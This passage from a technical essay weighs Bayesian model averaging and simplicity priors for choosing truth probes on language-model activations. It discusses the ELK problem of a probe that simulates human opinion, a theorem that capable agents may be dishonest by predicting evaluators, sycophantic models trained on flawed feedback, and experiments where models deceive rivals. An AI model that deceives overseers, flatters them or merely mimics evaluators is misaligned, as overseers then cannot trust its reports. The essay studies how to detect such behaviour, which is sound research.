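| 115 to 85 | 81.5% and 78.5% | 10¹⁸ to 1 | 4% |

In about 83% of samples, one probe ends up with more than 99% of the weight. But about one time in three, two independent samples of 1,000 statements would each put more than 99% of the weight on a different probe. A split of 105 to 95 would not be significant in an ordinary test, since a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

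BMA gives odds of a million to one because it includes only two explanations of the labels. If the labels followed Q's verdicts with a random 20% flipped, the disagreements should split about 160 to 40 in Q's favour. If they followed R's, the split should be about 40 to 160. The observed split of 105 to 95 is nearly ten standard deviations from the first prediction and more than eleven from the second. Both explanations fit very poorly, but BMA compares them only with each other, and Q's fits much better than R's.

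Calibration doesn't prevent the collapse. The probes are right 87.5% of the time when they agree and 50% of the time when they disagree, which averages out to 80%. The stated probability of 0.8 is therefore correct overall but far too high when the probes disagree, and only those statements affect the weights. If the probes were also overconfident and gave their verdicts a probability of 0.99, each disagreement would move the log-odds by 4.6 nats and the standard deviation would rise to 65.

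### What is known about equally wrong models

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters could have generated the data. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied Bayesian comparison of misspecified models because of a puzzle in evolutionary biology. Bayesian estimates of species' family trees so often give a grouping a probability of 100% that biologists commonly print the probability only when it is lower. Sometimes two analyses give near certainty to trees that can't both be right.

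Their simplest case, the fair-coin paradox, is almost the same as the probe calculation. The coin is fair, but one model sets the probability of heads at 40% and the other at 60%. The two models are equally wrong, and the tosses contain no information in favour of either. Yet after 1,000 tosses, a model's posterior probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of runs, and after a million tosses, in only 0.9%. In the probe calculation, the 200 disagreements correspond to the tosses, and one model has Q winning 80% of them while the other has Q winning 20%.

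Yang and Zhu show that this polarised behaviour depends on the models being distinct, meaning that they make different predictions even at their best settings. Two identical models keep their prior weights however much data arrives. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved that when two distinct models are equally wrong, the posterior probability of either one approaches a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 as independent data accumulate, rather than settling at a half.

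Their theorem also covers models that are nearly, but not exactly, equally good. The quantity that matters is the effect size η, the mean of the total log-likelihood ratio divided by its standard deviation. In large samples the better model takes all the weight with probability Φ(η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and otherwise the worse model takes it. At η = 2, the worse model still wins about one time in 50. For two probes with equal confidence, the effect size is approximately

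η ≈ g√n / √d

where g is the gap between their error rates and d is the fraction of labelled statements on which they disagree. With 1,000 labels, a gap of one percentage point and disagreement on 20% of statements, η is about 0.7, and the worse probe comes out ahead nearly a quarter of the time. Reaching η = 2 would take 8,000 labels. For Minka's error rates of 20% and 19.99%, and the same rate of disagreement, it would take 80 million.

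Extreme weights appear much sooner. With only 100 labels and 20 disagreements between equally accurate probes, one probe gets more than 99% of the weight in about half of all samples. Yang and Zhu write that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". When they changed the coin models to 0.42 and 0.6, so that the first was closer to the truth, the worse model still had a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets after 1,000 tosses. In a simulation with DNA sequences of 10,000 sites, where the true tree was the least wrong of three candidates, a wrong tree got more than 99% of the posterior probability in 16.6% of cases.

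Published research has the same instability. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a macroeconomic model, one of which had a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, one version got a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five of the nine. In a neuroscience study of how brain regions process speech, the original analysis gave a posterior probability of 1.00 to the hypothesis that sound enters the network through one region, but some resamples conclusively supported a different region.

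Oelrich and colleagues found that, in linear regression, the log Bayes factor varies more from sample to sample when the two models approximate the data in very different ways. How wrong the models are has no direct effect. Probes behave similarly, since the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor between two probes is 1.39 nats times the square root of the number of statements they disagree on. If Q and R disagreed on only two of the 1,000 statements, the standard deviation would be about 2 nats, and both probes would usually keep a noticeable share of the weight. BMA therefore tends to keep several probes when they are nearly interchangeable on the labelled statements, and to drop all but one when they differ. A short list of truth probes is also a finite list of separate models, and Reichelt and colleagues note that averaging over such a list is especially vulnerable to misspecification.

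Collecting more labels doesn't address the cause of the collapse. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally can't repair a misspecified model. The posterior still narrows around whichever option fits best, and its apparent certainty no longer reliably reflects the real uncertainty. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) makes the same point about models with continuous parameters, whose posteriors usually concentrate around a single setting even if no setting is right.

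### Labels that are not independent

BMA multiplies the labels' probabilities together, which treats each label as independent evidence. Domingos states this assumption when he derives the weights, but trusted labels seldom satisfy it. Truth-probe datasets often contain hundreds of statements built from one template, and many also include negations. A probe that misclassifies a claim about which country a city is in will probably misclassify the claim's negation too.

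Suppose the 200 disagreements fall into 20 topics with ten statements each, and whichever probe is right about one statement in a topic is right about all ten. There are then only 20 independent outcomes. If each counted once, the standard deviation of the log odds would be √20 × 1.39, or 6.2 nats. BMA counts each one ten times, which raises the standard deviation to 62 nats and typical odds to about 10²⁷ to one. A weaker correlation increases the standard deviation less. If the outcomes within a group of m labels have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten labels with a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation nearly doubles, from 19.6 to 38 nats. Writing more statements on the same 20 topics gives each outcome more weight but adds no independent outcomes.

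Neighbouring sites in a gene can evolve together and so carry less information than the analysis assumes. Yang and Zhu consider this as an explanation for the overconfident family trees, but they doubt it is the main cause because non-coding DNA, where sites probably evolve more independently, tends to give even more extreme probabilities. Correlation makes collapse worse, but collapse also occurs in the coin-toss calculation, where the labels are fully independent. Huggins and Miller's theorem also assumes independent data, and they leave the dependent case to future work.

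### When one candidate is right

A defender of BMA could object that these examples all leave the true model out of the candidates. None of Minka's circles is the correct rule, and neither of Yang and Zhu's coins is fair. Yang and Zhu mention the view that the polarised behaviour is "user error", because the user failed to include the true model. If exactly one candidate is right, a good method should concentrate the weight on it.

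In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) consider Bayesian model averaging (BMA) appropriate when the true model is on the list of candidates, a case known as M-closed. Otherwise, BMA ends up on the single candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for probes means the one whose predictions lose the fewest nats per label. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, tested both methods on simulated regressions with 100 data points and three candidate models. When one candidate was the true model, the average squared error was 0.03 for BMA and 0.043 for stacking. When the true model mixed variables from all three candidates, the errors were 0.56 for BMA and 0.45 for stacking. BMA also had a slightly lower error than stacking, 0.54 against 0.57, in one case where the true model was not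 on the list but the missing terms acted like extra noise.

Choosing among truth probes looks like an M-closed problem, because one candidate is correct if the model has a feature that represents its beliefs and the search has found it. But the weights indicate which feature the labels follow, and people would have written the same labels whichever direction in the network carried the model's beliefs.

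The list includes the candidate that generated the labels only if the labellers wrote down what they believed, in which case collapse onto H is correct. If they looked up every answer in a reliable source, the labels follow the facts. Neither B nor H generated those labels, because the model and people both have some false beliefs. Both candidates are then misspecified, and the average collapses onto the one whose mistakes on the labelled statements are penalized less, or onto one of them by chance if they are about equally good.

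The labels carry some information about the model's beliefs, but only under a further assumption, such as that a capable model is right about most easy statements. On that assumption, a probe that matches 60% of the labels is unlikely to be reading the belief feature. Small differences in accuracy are much weaker evidence. Someone who expects the model to be right about somewhere between 80% and 100% of the statements has almost no reason to prefer a probe with 95% accuracy to one with 94%. BMA gives the more accurate probe 17 times as much weight on 100 labels, and more than two trillion times as much on 1,000. Additional labels make the estimate of each probe's accuracy more precise, but they don't show how accurate the model's own beliefs are.

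## Can fit to held-out labels identify the model's beliefs?

Probe B tracks the model's beliefs, and probe H tracks human opinion. Labels help distinguish between them only where their verdicts differ. If each probe again gives its own verdict a probability of 0.9, a label's effect on the odds in favour of B depends on whether the model or human opinion is right about the statement, and on what the labeller writes down.

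| People's belief | Model's belief | Label | Odds in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | Unchanged |
| Right | Wrong | Correct | Divided by 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Repeats people's mistake | Divided by 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Correct | Multiplied by 9 |

Only the last row moves weight towards B, and it requires a label that contradicts what people would believe. But labels usually come from people writing down what they believe. If H accurately tracks the labellers' opinions, every label matches H's prediction, so the odds for B can fall or stay level but can't rise. This is true even if every label is correct, because a correct label still lowers the odds for B when people are right about the statement and the model is wrong.

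### When both probes match every label

If B and H give every labelled statement the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1 however many labels there are, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The direct translator and the human simulator also fit the labels equally well when the labels contain no mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear which one training would produce.

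An exact tie requires equal probabilities as well as equal verdicts. Suppose both probes are right on the same 98% of 1,000 labelled statements, but B gives its verdicts a probability of 0.9 and H gives them 0.95. H gains about 0.039 nats per label, or 39 nats in total, which makes the odds about 10¹⁷ to one in its favour. This gap reflects only calibration, since the two probes never disagree. Calibrating both on a separate set of labels would remove most of it, but with enough labels, small differences in how their scores are spread can still produce a winner. Anyone who computes these weights should therefore check how much of the log-odds comes from statements on which the verdicts differ. If none does, the weights contain no information about which probe reads the model's beliefs.

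Cross-validation doesn't distinguish B from H either. A researcher usually divides the labels into, say, ten parts, fits each probe on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. This detects a probe that has memorised its training statements. But each test set is a random sample of the same easy statements, on which B and H agree.

Holding out a whole dataset is a stricter test, and many candidates fail it. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on a single dataset did little better than chance on others, while training on several datasets raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one unusual kind of lying and got an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, which means it ranked most true-false pairs backwards. These tests are worth running because they eliminate probes that track neither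 belief nor opinion.

Held-out labels don't separate a probe that tracks the model's beliefs from one that tracks well-informed human opinion, because researchers can only score a probe on questions whose answers somebody knows. The same limit applies to Bao and colleagues' more encouraging finding that truth probes trained with limited supervision generalise reasonably well, including from simple statements to question answering. A probe that tracked well-informed human opinion would presumably do just as well on those questions.

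### When the labellers are wrong

If the labellers share three misconceptions that the model doesn't hold, that is enough to produce the 729 to 1 odds for H from the vault example. Training also tends to favour a human simulator, because it copies the labellers' mistakes. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues say that an honest reporter in some sense needs labels with no systematic errors.

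Labelling errors shift the odds further as the dataset grows, because the errors all favour H and the correct labels on easy statements leave the odds unchanged. This is surprising, since a few errors in a large dataset usually have little effect. If labellers share a misconception about one statement in 500, then 500 labels contain about one such error and give H odds of 9 to 1. With 5,000 labels, there are about ten errors and the odds are 3.5 billion to 1.

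Some labelling errors favour neither probe. If a labeller clicks the wrong button on a statement about which B and H agree, the fit of both probes falls by the same amount. One labeller's private confusion also favours neither, unless H happens to predict it. Friedl and colleagues similarly distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from systematic ones, which an AI system can learn to predict. If the mistakes are only noise, honest answers may still earn the most reward. The errors that matter for comparing B and H are the ones H predicts, namely misconceptions that many people share.

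Christiano and his co-authors thought that imperfect labels would be easier to deal with than the tie, and that a method with some other reason to favour the honest reporter could tolerate a few errors. BMA makes it possible to calculate how many. Each error reduces the log odds in favour of B by log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the prior favoured B by 20 bits, about a million to one, B would still be more probable than its rival after six errors, but not after seven. If the probes gave their verdicts a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, each error would reduce the log odds by 6.6 bits, and the same prior would be enough for only three errors.

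The ARC report suggests several ways to reduce the number of errors. One is to penalise an answer only when a human considers it unambiguously worse than some alternative. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, so that the labeller abstains when in doubt. Both would make the remaining labels more accurate, but they would also make it harder to choose between probes. Labellers would tend to abstain on doubtful statements, where B and H are most likely to differ, so B and H would probably fit the remaining labels equally well. A third is to use fewer labels. If 10,000 are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas a billion labels would require a rate of about one in a billion.

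The most useful suggestion for probes is to find the few labels that decide the outcome, then discard or recheck them. Finding these labels in a large neural network takes an elaborate calculation with gradients, but it is easy for two fixed probes, because a label's influence is its log-likelihood ratio. If B and H disagree on three of 1,000 labelled statements, those three labels provide all the evidence about which probe to prefer, and someone could spend a week checking each. Discarding them would restore the tie. Correcting a mistaken label has a larger effect than discarding it, because the label then multiplies B's odds by 9 instead of dividing them by 9. Three corrections would change the odds from 729 to 1 for H to 729 to 1 for B. But the person who rechecks the labels must know more than the original labellers did, or they will repeat the same mistakes.

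Information about who wrote each label may also help. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained language models on flawed feedback, with a description of the evaluator in each prompt. At test time, they described a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's simple addition was correct. The reward partly favoured agreeing with the user, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted 21.6% of the wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training. The method was unreliable, however, as three of the nine runs remained sycophantic.

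These experiments changed a model's behaviour and did not involve choosing a probe. With probes, a researcher could compute the Bayes factor separately for labels from novices and from specialists. If H led widely on the novices' labels but little or not at all on the specialists', the lead would probably come from misconceptions. If H led equally on both, B would more likely be wrong about those statements.

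### Where the decisive labels could come from

Each correct label on a statement that people have wrong and the model has right multiplies the odds for B by 9, so two of them give odds of 81 to 1, or a weight of 0.988 for B if the priors are equal. Even if B started at about one in a million, as it did when every mixture of H's directions counted as a separate candidate, eight such labels would raise its weight to about 0.98. The evidence for B would still be strong if the model were right about only 80% of the statements that people have wrong. Of ten correct labels on those statements, typically eight would each multiply the odds by 9, and the other two would leave them unchanged because both probes would be wrong. With equal priors, the odds for B would then be about 43 million to one.

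People trust a label when the answer seems clear to them, but on these statements either the wrong answer seems clear or no answer does. A correct label therefore has to come from someone who knows something that the people H simulates do not.

One possibility is to wait for later observations to supply the labels. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could check until September 1846, when Johann Galle observed it through a telescope about one degree from the predicted position. Labels of this kind would separate B from H if people had expected one answer, the model had worked out the other, and a later observation had settled the matter.

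The timing of the correction matters. If the model's training data include the correction, people today know it too, and B and H agree again. If the data stop earlier, the model has learned from people who held the mistaken view, and may well share it. Sturgeon and colleagues have 15 historical characters and, for each, 120 statements that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false. These labels could eliminate a probe for Victorian opinion, but not one for present-day opinion.

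A probe might also track what experts would say. Cho and his co-authors open with the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which many people would accept. On adversarially chosen misconceptions, they found that probes did far better than methods based on the uncertainty in the model's output. Labels on such statements are evidence against a probe for what an average person would say, but a probe for what a geographer would say fits them well.

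Christiano and his co-authors imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching the footage, and then labels what really happened. If the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit number 9 while the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observers gets this case wrong. A reporter that simulates someone patient enough to check all 100 gets it right, but still fails when an AI system exploits physics that no human understands. If the operator has AI assistance, the reporter has to simulate someone better informed, but it can still fit the labels that way. Labels from any source can be evidence against a reporter that simulates less informed people, but not against one that simulates the source itself.

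The ARC report looks for methods that work in the worst case, so one conceivable simulator is enough to reject a proposal. But someone choosing among actual probes needs to worry only about features the network contains. Text is full of lay and expert opinion, so a model could easily represent each, but it is much less likely to represent the opinion of an imaginary expert who has checked everything. If Burns is right that models represent few truth-like features, expert labels on common misconceptions could eliminate most of the serious rivals.

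### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about the ambiguity between honesty and simulation. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. The diagram includes a fact Y, the agent's answer D, the evaluator's judgment E and the reward U. The evaluator may be unable to observe Y, so it makes its best guess from what it can observe. The agent receives a reward of 1 if D matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

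The environment can change, for example when a wind gauge jams and always reads zero, and training covers only some of the possible conditions. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest expected reward in each of them. It is honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable.

The first result concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training, so the best prediction of E sometimes differs from the best prediction of Y. Under the theorem's conditions, every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because it scores higher by predicting the evaluator. The second result, the impossibility theorem, concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce one that simulates the evaluator.

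The proof of the second result uses an agent whose goal is always to match the evaluator. In training, the evaluator is always right, so this agent gives the same answers as one whose goal is to tell the truth. Both earn the maximum reward, so a strategy that could return any agent with the maximum reward could return either. Outside training, the agent that matches the evaluator gives a false answer whenever the evaluator would be wrong.

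"Indifferent" here means that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could output either agent. The theorem therefore doesn't give a probability that training will produce a simulator, and it doesn't apply when there is some reason to think the training strategy favors honest agents. The framework also assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about the value of one of them. These assumptions leave out the problem of translating between different concepts, which would probably make honest answers harder to obtain. The first result needs further conditions, including that the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment except its reward.

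The theorem is about training agents, but the argument also applies to choosing probes if likelihood replaces reward. When B and H assign the same probabilities to every label, a rule that uses only fit can't distinguish between them. When the labels contain shared misconceptions, H fits better, and BMA shifts the odds towards it by a factor of 9 for each misconception. The theorem concerns behaviour, whereas probes read the model's internal activations, but this difference doesn't help unless something other than the probes' verdicts affects the choice, because the labels test only those verdicts. An unequal prior would break the tie, but it could favour either probe.

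### Confidence where people have no opinion

Burns proposed a test that needs no labels. A model with more knowledge than people should be able to answer some questions that no human can. He expected the human-simulator feature to assign about equal probability to "true" and "false" on these questions, and the belief feature to give a confident answer. A researcher could run both probes on such questions and see which one's output stays near 0.5.

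A commenter objected that a simulated human might be confident and wrong, especially when people think they have all the relevant information. The vault is one example, since a person who sees a diamond on the screen has no reason to hesitate. The luminiferous aether is another, since many nineteenth-century physicists firmly believed in it. Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this version might work.

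The reply limits where the test can be used but doesn't make it conclusive. The test only works on questions where the model has an opinion and people don't, and without labels it is hard to know which questions those are. If the model doesn't know the answers either, both probes should stay near 0.5. The belief feature may also be harder to read on difficult questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that truth probes generalise much less well when a statement takes even a few more steps of computation to check. A probe that reads beliefs on easy statements could therefore give values near 0.5 on hard ones and be mistaken for a human simulator.

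High confidence is weak evidence too. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested probes and prompting methods on a mixture of solutions to school mathematics problems and political value judgments. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give intermediate scores to the political claims, which have no objective answer. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC above 0.8. But every method that didn't train on the correct labels for this task was almost as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. The mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variance in each method's scores, where 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out on both kinds of statement.

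This does not directly test Burns's prediction, because people have strong opinions about politics. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of text is unrealistic. Still, their result makes it risky to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. CCS adds to the risk because its second penalty pushes the probe toward confident outputs, whatever feature it has found. Confidence also depends on the scale of a probe's scores, so it is fairest to compare each probe's confidence on these questions with its own confidence on easy ones.

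Suppose, for illustration, that a belief probe has a 70% chance of passing the test, a human-opinion probe 20%, and a probe for some other prominent feature 70%. A pass would multiply the odds for belief over human opinion by 3.5, which is less than the effect of one correct label on a disputed statement. It would leave the odds between belief and the other feature unchanged. Asking 1,000 questions instead of 100 would measure a probe's confidence more precisely, but it wouldn't count as ten tests, because the main uncertainty is about how each kind of feature behaves. Burns saw a similar problem with a feature for what a misaligned AI system would say, which could be just as confident as the belief feature. He suggested a separate test for it.

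The test becomes much stronger if someone can later measure the answers. Suppose B assigns a probability of 0.9 to its verdict and H assigns 0.5. The odds in favour of B grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each time B is right and shrink by a factor of 5 each time it is wrong. Four correct answers in a row give odds of about 10 to 1. B gains on average only if it is right more than about 73% of the time, so being confident without knowing the answers would lower its odds.

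Each of these labels is worth about a quarter as much as a correct label on a statement that people have wrong, but they may be easier to collect. A laboratory could measure a property of many new compounds for which chemists have no expectation, and compare the results with the probes' earlier outputs. Even a simulator of a human expert could not predict the results unless people could have worked them out. The method requires a model that knows more than people do about something measurable. A probe that reads the model's beliefs about compounds also might not read its beliefs about whether someone has tampered with a camera.

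### A correlation left by human reasoning

Christiano and his co-authors describe another check that doesn't need labels on disputed statements. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which often corrupts the camera. The predictor accounts for this effect, but people don't understand it. It assigns a 49% probability to tampering and a 1% probability to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond appears safe in about half of the predicted videos.

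A simulated person has to explain why the diamond so often appears safe. Tampering and a successful defence seem equally likely to this person, so the human simulator gives each a probability of about 25%. Because either one is enough to explain the picture, it gives both together a probability of only 0.5%, whereas independent events with these probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% for tampering, 1% for a safe diamond and about 0.5% for both, as independence predicts. A strong negative correlation between "the camera was tampered with" and "the diamond is safe" would therefore point to the human simulator.

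Christiano and colleagues warn that a reporter trained to pass this check could learn to find and cancel such correlations. A simple probe not trained against the check is less likely to do so. But the check needs both a second probe for tampering and a case in which the model understands a mechanism that people have missed.

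## How does simplicity become a prior weight?

If probes B and H fit the trusted labels equally well, their posterior weights depend only on the prior. One way to set the prior is to give simpler candidates more weight and to measure simplicity in bits. Suppose someone describes every probe in an agreed coding language, and the description of probe k takes Lₖ bits. Its prior weight is then

πₖ = 2^(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ 2^(−Lⱼ)

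so each extra bit halves a probe's weight.

The rule comes from a correspondence between codes and probabilities, which Grünwald calls the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. The Kraft inequality states that the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords in such a code can't exceed one, where L is a codeword's length in bits. So 2^(−L) behaves like a probability, and a 3-bit codeword corresponds to a probability of 1/8. The inequality also limits how many short descriptions there can be. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer.

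The lengths therefore can't be arbitrary. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) builds a prior of this kind over a small set of programs that generate sequences. The values of 2^(−L) add up to 0.8208, and dividing each by that total gives the prior. Shortening the codewords for two families of rules to two bits would have raised the total to 1.0708, which is too high for any prefix code.

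### From bits to odds

Only differences in description length matter, because an extra 100 bits on every candidate would cancel out. If H's description is 10 bits shorter than B's, the prior odds are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, in H's favour. H then has 99.9% of the prior weight, so the average is almost entirely H before any labels are used. Ten bits is a small difference, since computers typically use 16 or 32 bits to store a single parameter.

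Labels can overturn this prior, since each correct label on a disputed statement that B gets right multiplies B's odds by 9. Three such labels multiply them by 729, which still leaves H ahead by 1.4 to 1, and a fourth puts B ahead by 6.4 to 1. Each label adds about 3.2 bits, so overturning a 100-bit advantage takes 32 labels and overturning a 1,000-bit advantage takes 316.

Taking logarithms of the posterior weight puts simplicity and fit in the same units:

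−log₂ wₖ = Lₖ − Σᵢ log₂ pₖ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + constant

The sum over labels, with its minus sign, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has probe k. If the probe gives its verdict a probability of 0.9, the label takes 0.15 bits when the verdict is correct and 3.3 bits when it is wrong. The simplest version of the minimum description length (MDL) principle picks the hypothesis with the smallest total, whereas BMA keeps every candidate and halves a candidate's weight for each extra bit in its total. When the totals differ by dozens of bits, the two methods give practically the same answer.

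### How long is a linear probe?

The most obvious measure of a probe's length is the number of weights times the number of bits used to store each one. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Every linear probe on those activations has this same length, so B and H get the same prior weight. A difference in prior weight can only come from something else, such as how precisely the weights must be stated.

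Suppose H still gives the same verdicts with its weights rounded to 7 bits each, but B needs 8. H's description is then 4,096 bits shorter, and B would need nearly 1,300 correct labels on disputed statements to make up the difference. Grünwald gives a rule for how precisely to state the parameters. With n data points, a precision of about 1/√n is enough, which takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits per parameter, or 5 bits for 1,000 labels. This is a large-sample result, so it is only a rough guide for a probe with more weights than labels.

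Rounding does little harm if few statements lie close to the boundary between "true" and "false". *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) makes this precise for linear classifiers. If every training example is at least a distance γ (the margin) from the boundary, the classifier can be compressed to about 1/γ² non-zero weights, up to a constant factor. Halving the margin therefore roughly quadruples the number of weights to describe. But the margin also depends on the units. Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the margin ten times wider without changing any classification, and *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021) explains that margin-based bounds include a limit on the size of the inputs for this reason.

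Counting weights does separate linear probes from neural ones. Adding one hidden layer of 100 units to a probe on the same activations raises the count to about 410,000 weights. At 16 bits per weight, the description grows by 6.5 million bits, so the prior effectively excludes the neural probe.

Other measures add the logarithm of the running time to the description length. Two linear probes on the same layer require the same number of multiplications, so this term is the same for both. Reading layer 30 instead of layer 10 requires about three times as much of the language model's computation, but that adds only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. This difference appears only if the measure counts the computation that produces the activations, and most measures don't.

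### Weight decay and the choice of units

Many researchers already use a simplicity prior when they train a probe. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior centred on zero over them. If that prior has variance σ², the description length of a probe with weights θ is

L(θ) = ‖θ‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose this sum is 30 for B and 16 for H. With σ² = 1, H's description is about 10 bits shorter. With σ² = 4 the difference is 2.5 bits, and with σ² = 0.1 it is 101 bits, so the choice of σ² can make the same prior negligible or overwhelming.

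The Gaussian prior also penalises confidence. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 2.2, and 0.99 to a score of 4.6. Raising the probability a probe assigns to its verdicts from 0.9 to 0.99, without changing its direction, therefore requires weights about 2.1 times as large, which makes the penalty about 4.4 times as high.

Rescaling the activations can reverse the probes' ranking by simplicity. Suppose B reads four coordinates, each of which is +1 if the model takes a statement to be true and −1 if it takes it to be false. H reads a single coordinate, which is +4 or −4 depending on what people believe. To reach a score of 2.2, B needs a weight of 0.55 on each of its four coordinates, and H needs 0.55 on its one. With σ² = 0.1, H's description is 6.5 bits shorter, which gives odds of about 90 to 1 in its favour. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation, a common preprocessing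 step, changes H's coordinate to +1 or −1, so H needs a weight of 2.2, while B's weights stay the same. B's description is now 26 bits shorter, and the odds are about 70 million to one in B's favour, although both probes give the same outputs as before.

Whitening, a more thorough rescaling, removes the preference altogether. It transforms the activations so that their variance is 1 in every direction. The variance of a probe's scores then equals ‖θ‖², so probes whose scores have equal variance get the same prior weight.

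CCS divides activations by their standard deviation, according to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, whereas Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, fitted L2-regularised probes to unstandardised activations. In Jayabahu's experiments, a language model's task is to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to report its opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the prescribed answer, so labels from those conversations can't be used to tell which of the two a probe detects. Jayabahu notes that the regularised fit may still have a unique solution.

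In a Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived rivals, a probe fitted only on ally conversations scored an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival conversations, as expected if it tracked the prescribed answer. In a Mistral-7B model that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the AUC was 0.969. In both cases the training labels fit the true bit and the prescribed answer equally well, so the difference in results depended on the activations and the fitting procedure, including its weight penalty.

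### Minimum-description-length probing

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort it takes to extract a property from the activations. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

In the variational code, Alice sends a probe along with the labels. She specifies a distribution over its weights instead of exact values, which takes fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. The probe's code length is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and a prior that she and Bob have agreed on. She adds the expected code length of the labels given the probe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the total as an upper bound on the description length.

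In the online code, Alice sends the labels in batches and never sends a probe. She sends a small first batch without compression, and she and Bob each train the same probe on it, using the same algorithm and random seed. She uses this probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. The code is short if a few examples are enough to learn the property.

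Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, an early language model. One task was to predict each word's part of speech. The other was a control task that gave each distinct word a random tag, so a probe could only succeed by memorising. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 96.3% for the random tags and 93.7% for the real parts of speech. But the variational code needed 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the parts of speech, and the online code needed 302 and 173. Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags, but none had a shorter code for them.

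These code lengths can't be used directly as Lₖ. They already include the bits needed to encode the labels, so multiplying 2^(−L) by the likelihood of the same labels would count the fit twice. The variational code avoids this problem by counting the bits for the probe separately, but B and H still agree on easy statements, so Alice would send the same message for either probe's verdicts on those. To get different lengths, a researcher would have to compress each probe's verdicts on a sample that includes disputed statements. This requires no trusted labels, but the result would depend on which disputed statements were in the sample.

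### Bayesian evidence for probes

The Bayesian evidence for a family of probes, also called the marginal likelihood, is the probability that a probe drawn at random from the family's prior would generate the observed labels. Ten true/false labels, for example, can form 1,024 patterns. A family so flexible that it produces every pattern equally often has evidence of 1/1,024. So does a family so rigid that its probes always output 0.5. A family that produces only 16 patterns, equally often and including the observed one, has evidence of 1/16.

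For families with continuous weights, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) approximates the evidence as the fit of the best weights multiplied by the Occam factor, which is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the labels narrow a weight to 1/1,024 of its original range, the Occam factor lowers the family's log evidence by 10 bits.

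Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, applied this idea to probes. For activations h, labels y and a family of probes P, the evidence is

p(y | h, P) = ∫ p(y | f) p(f | h, P) df

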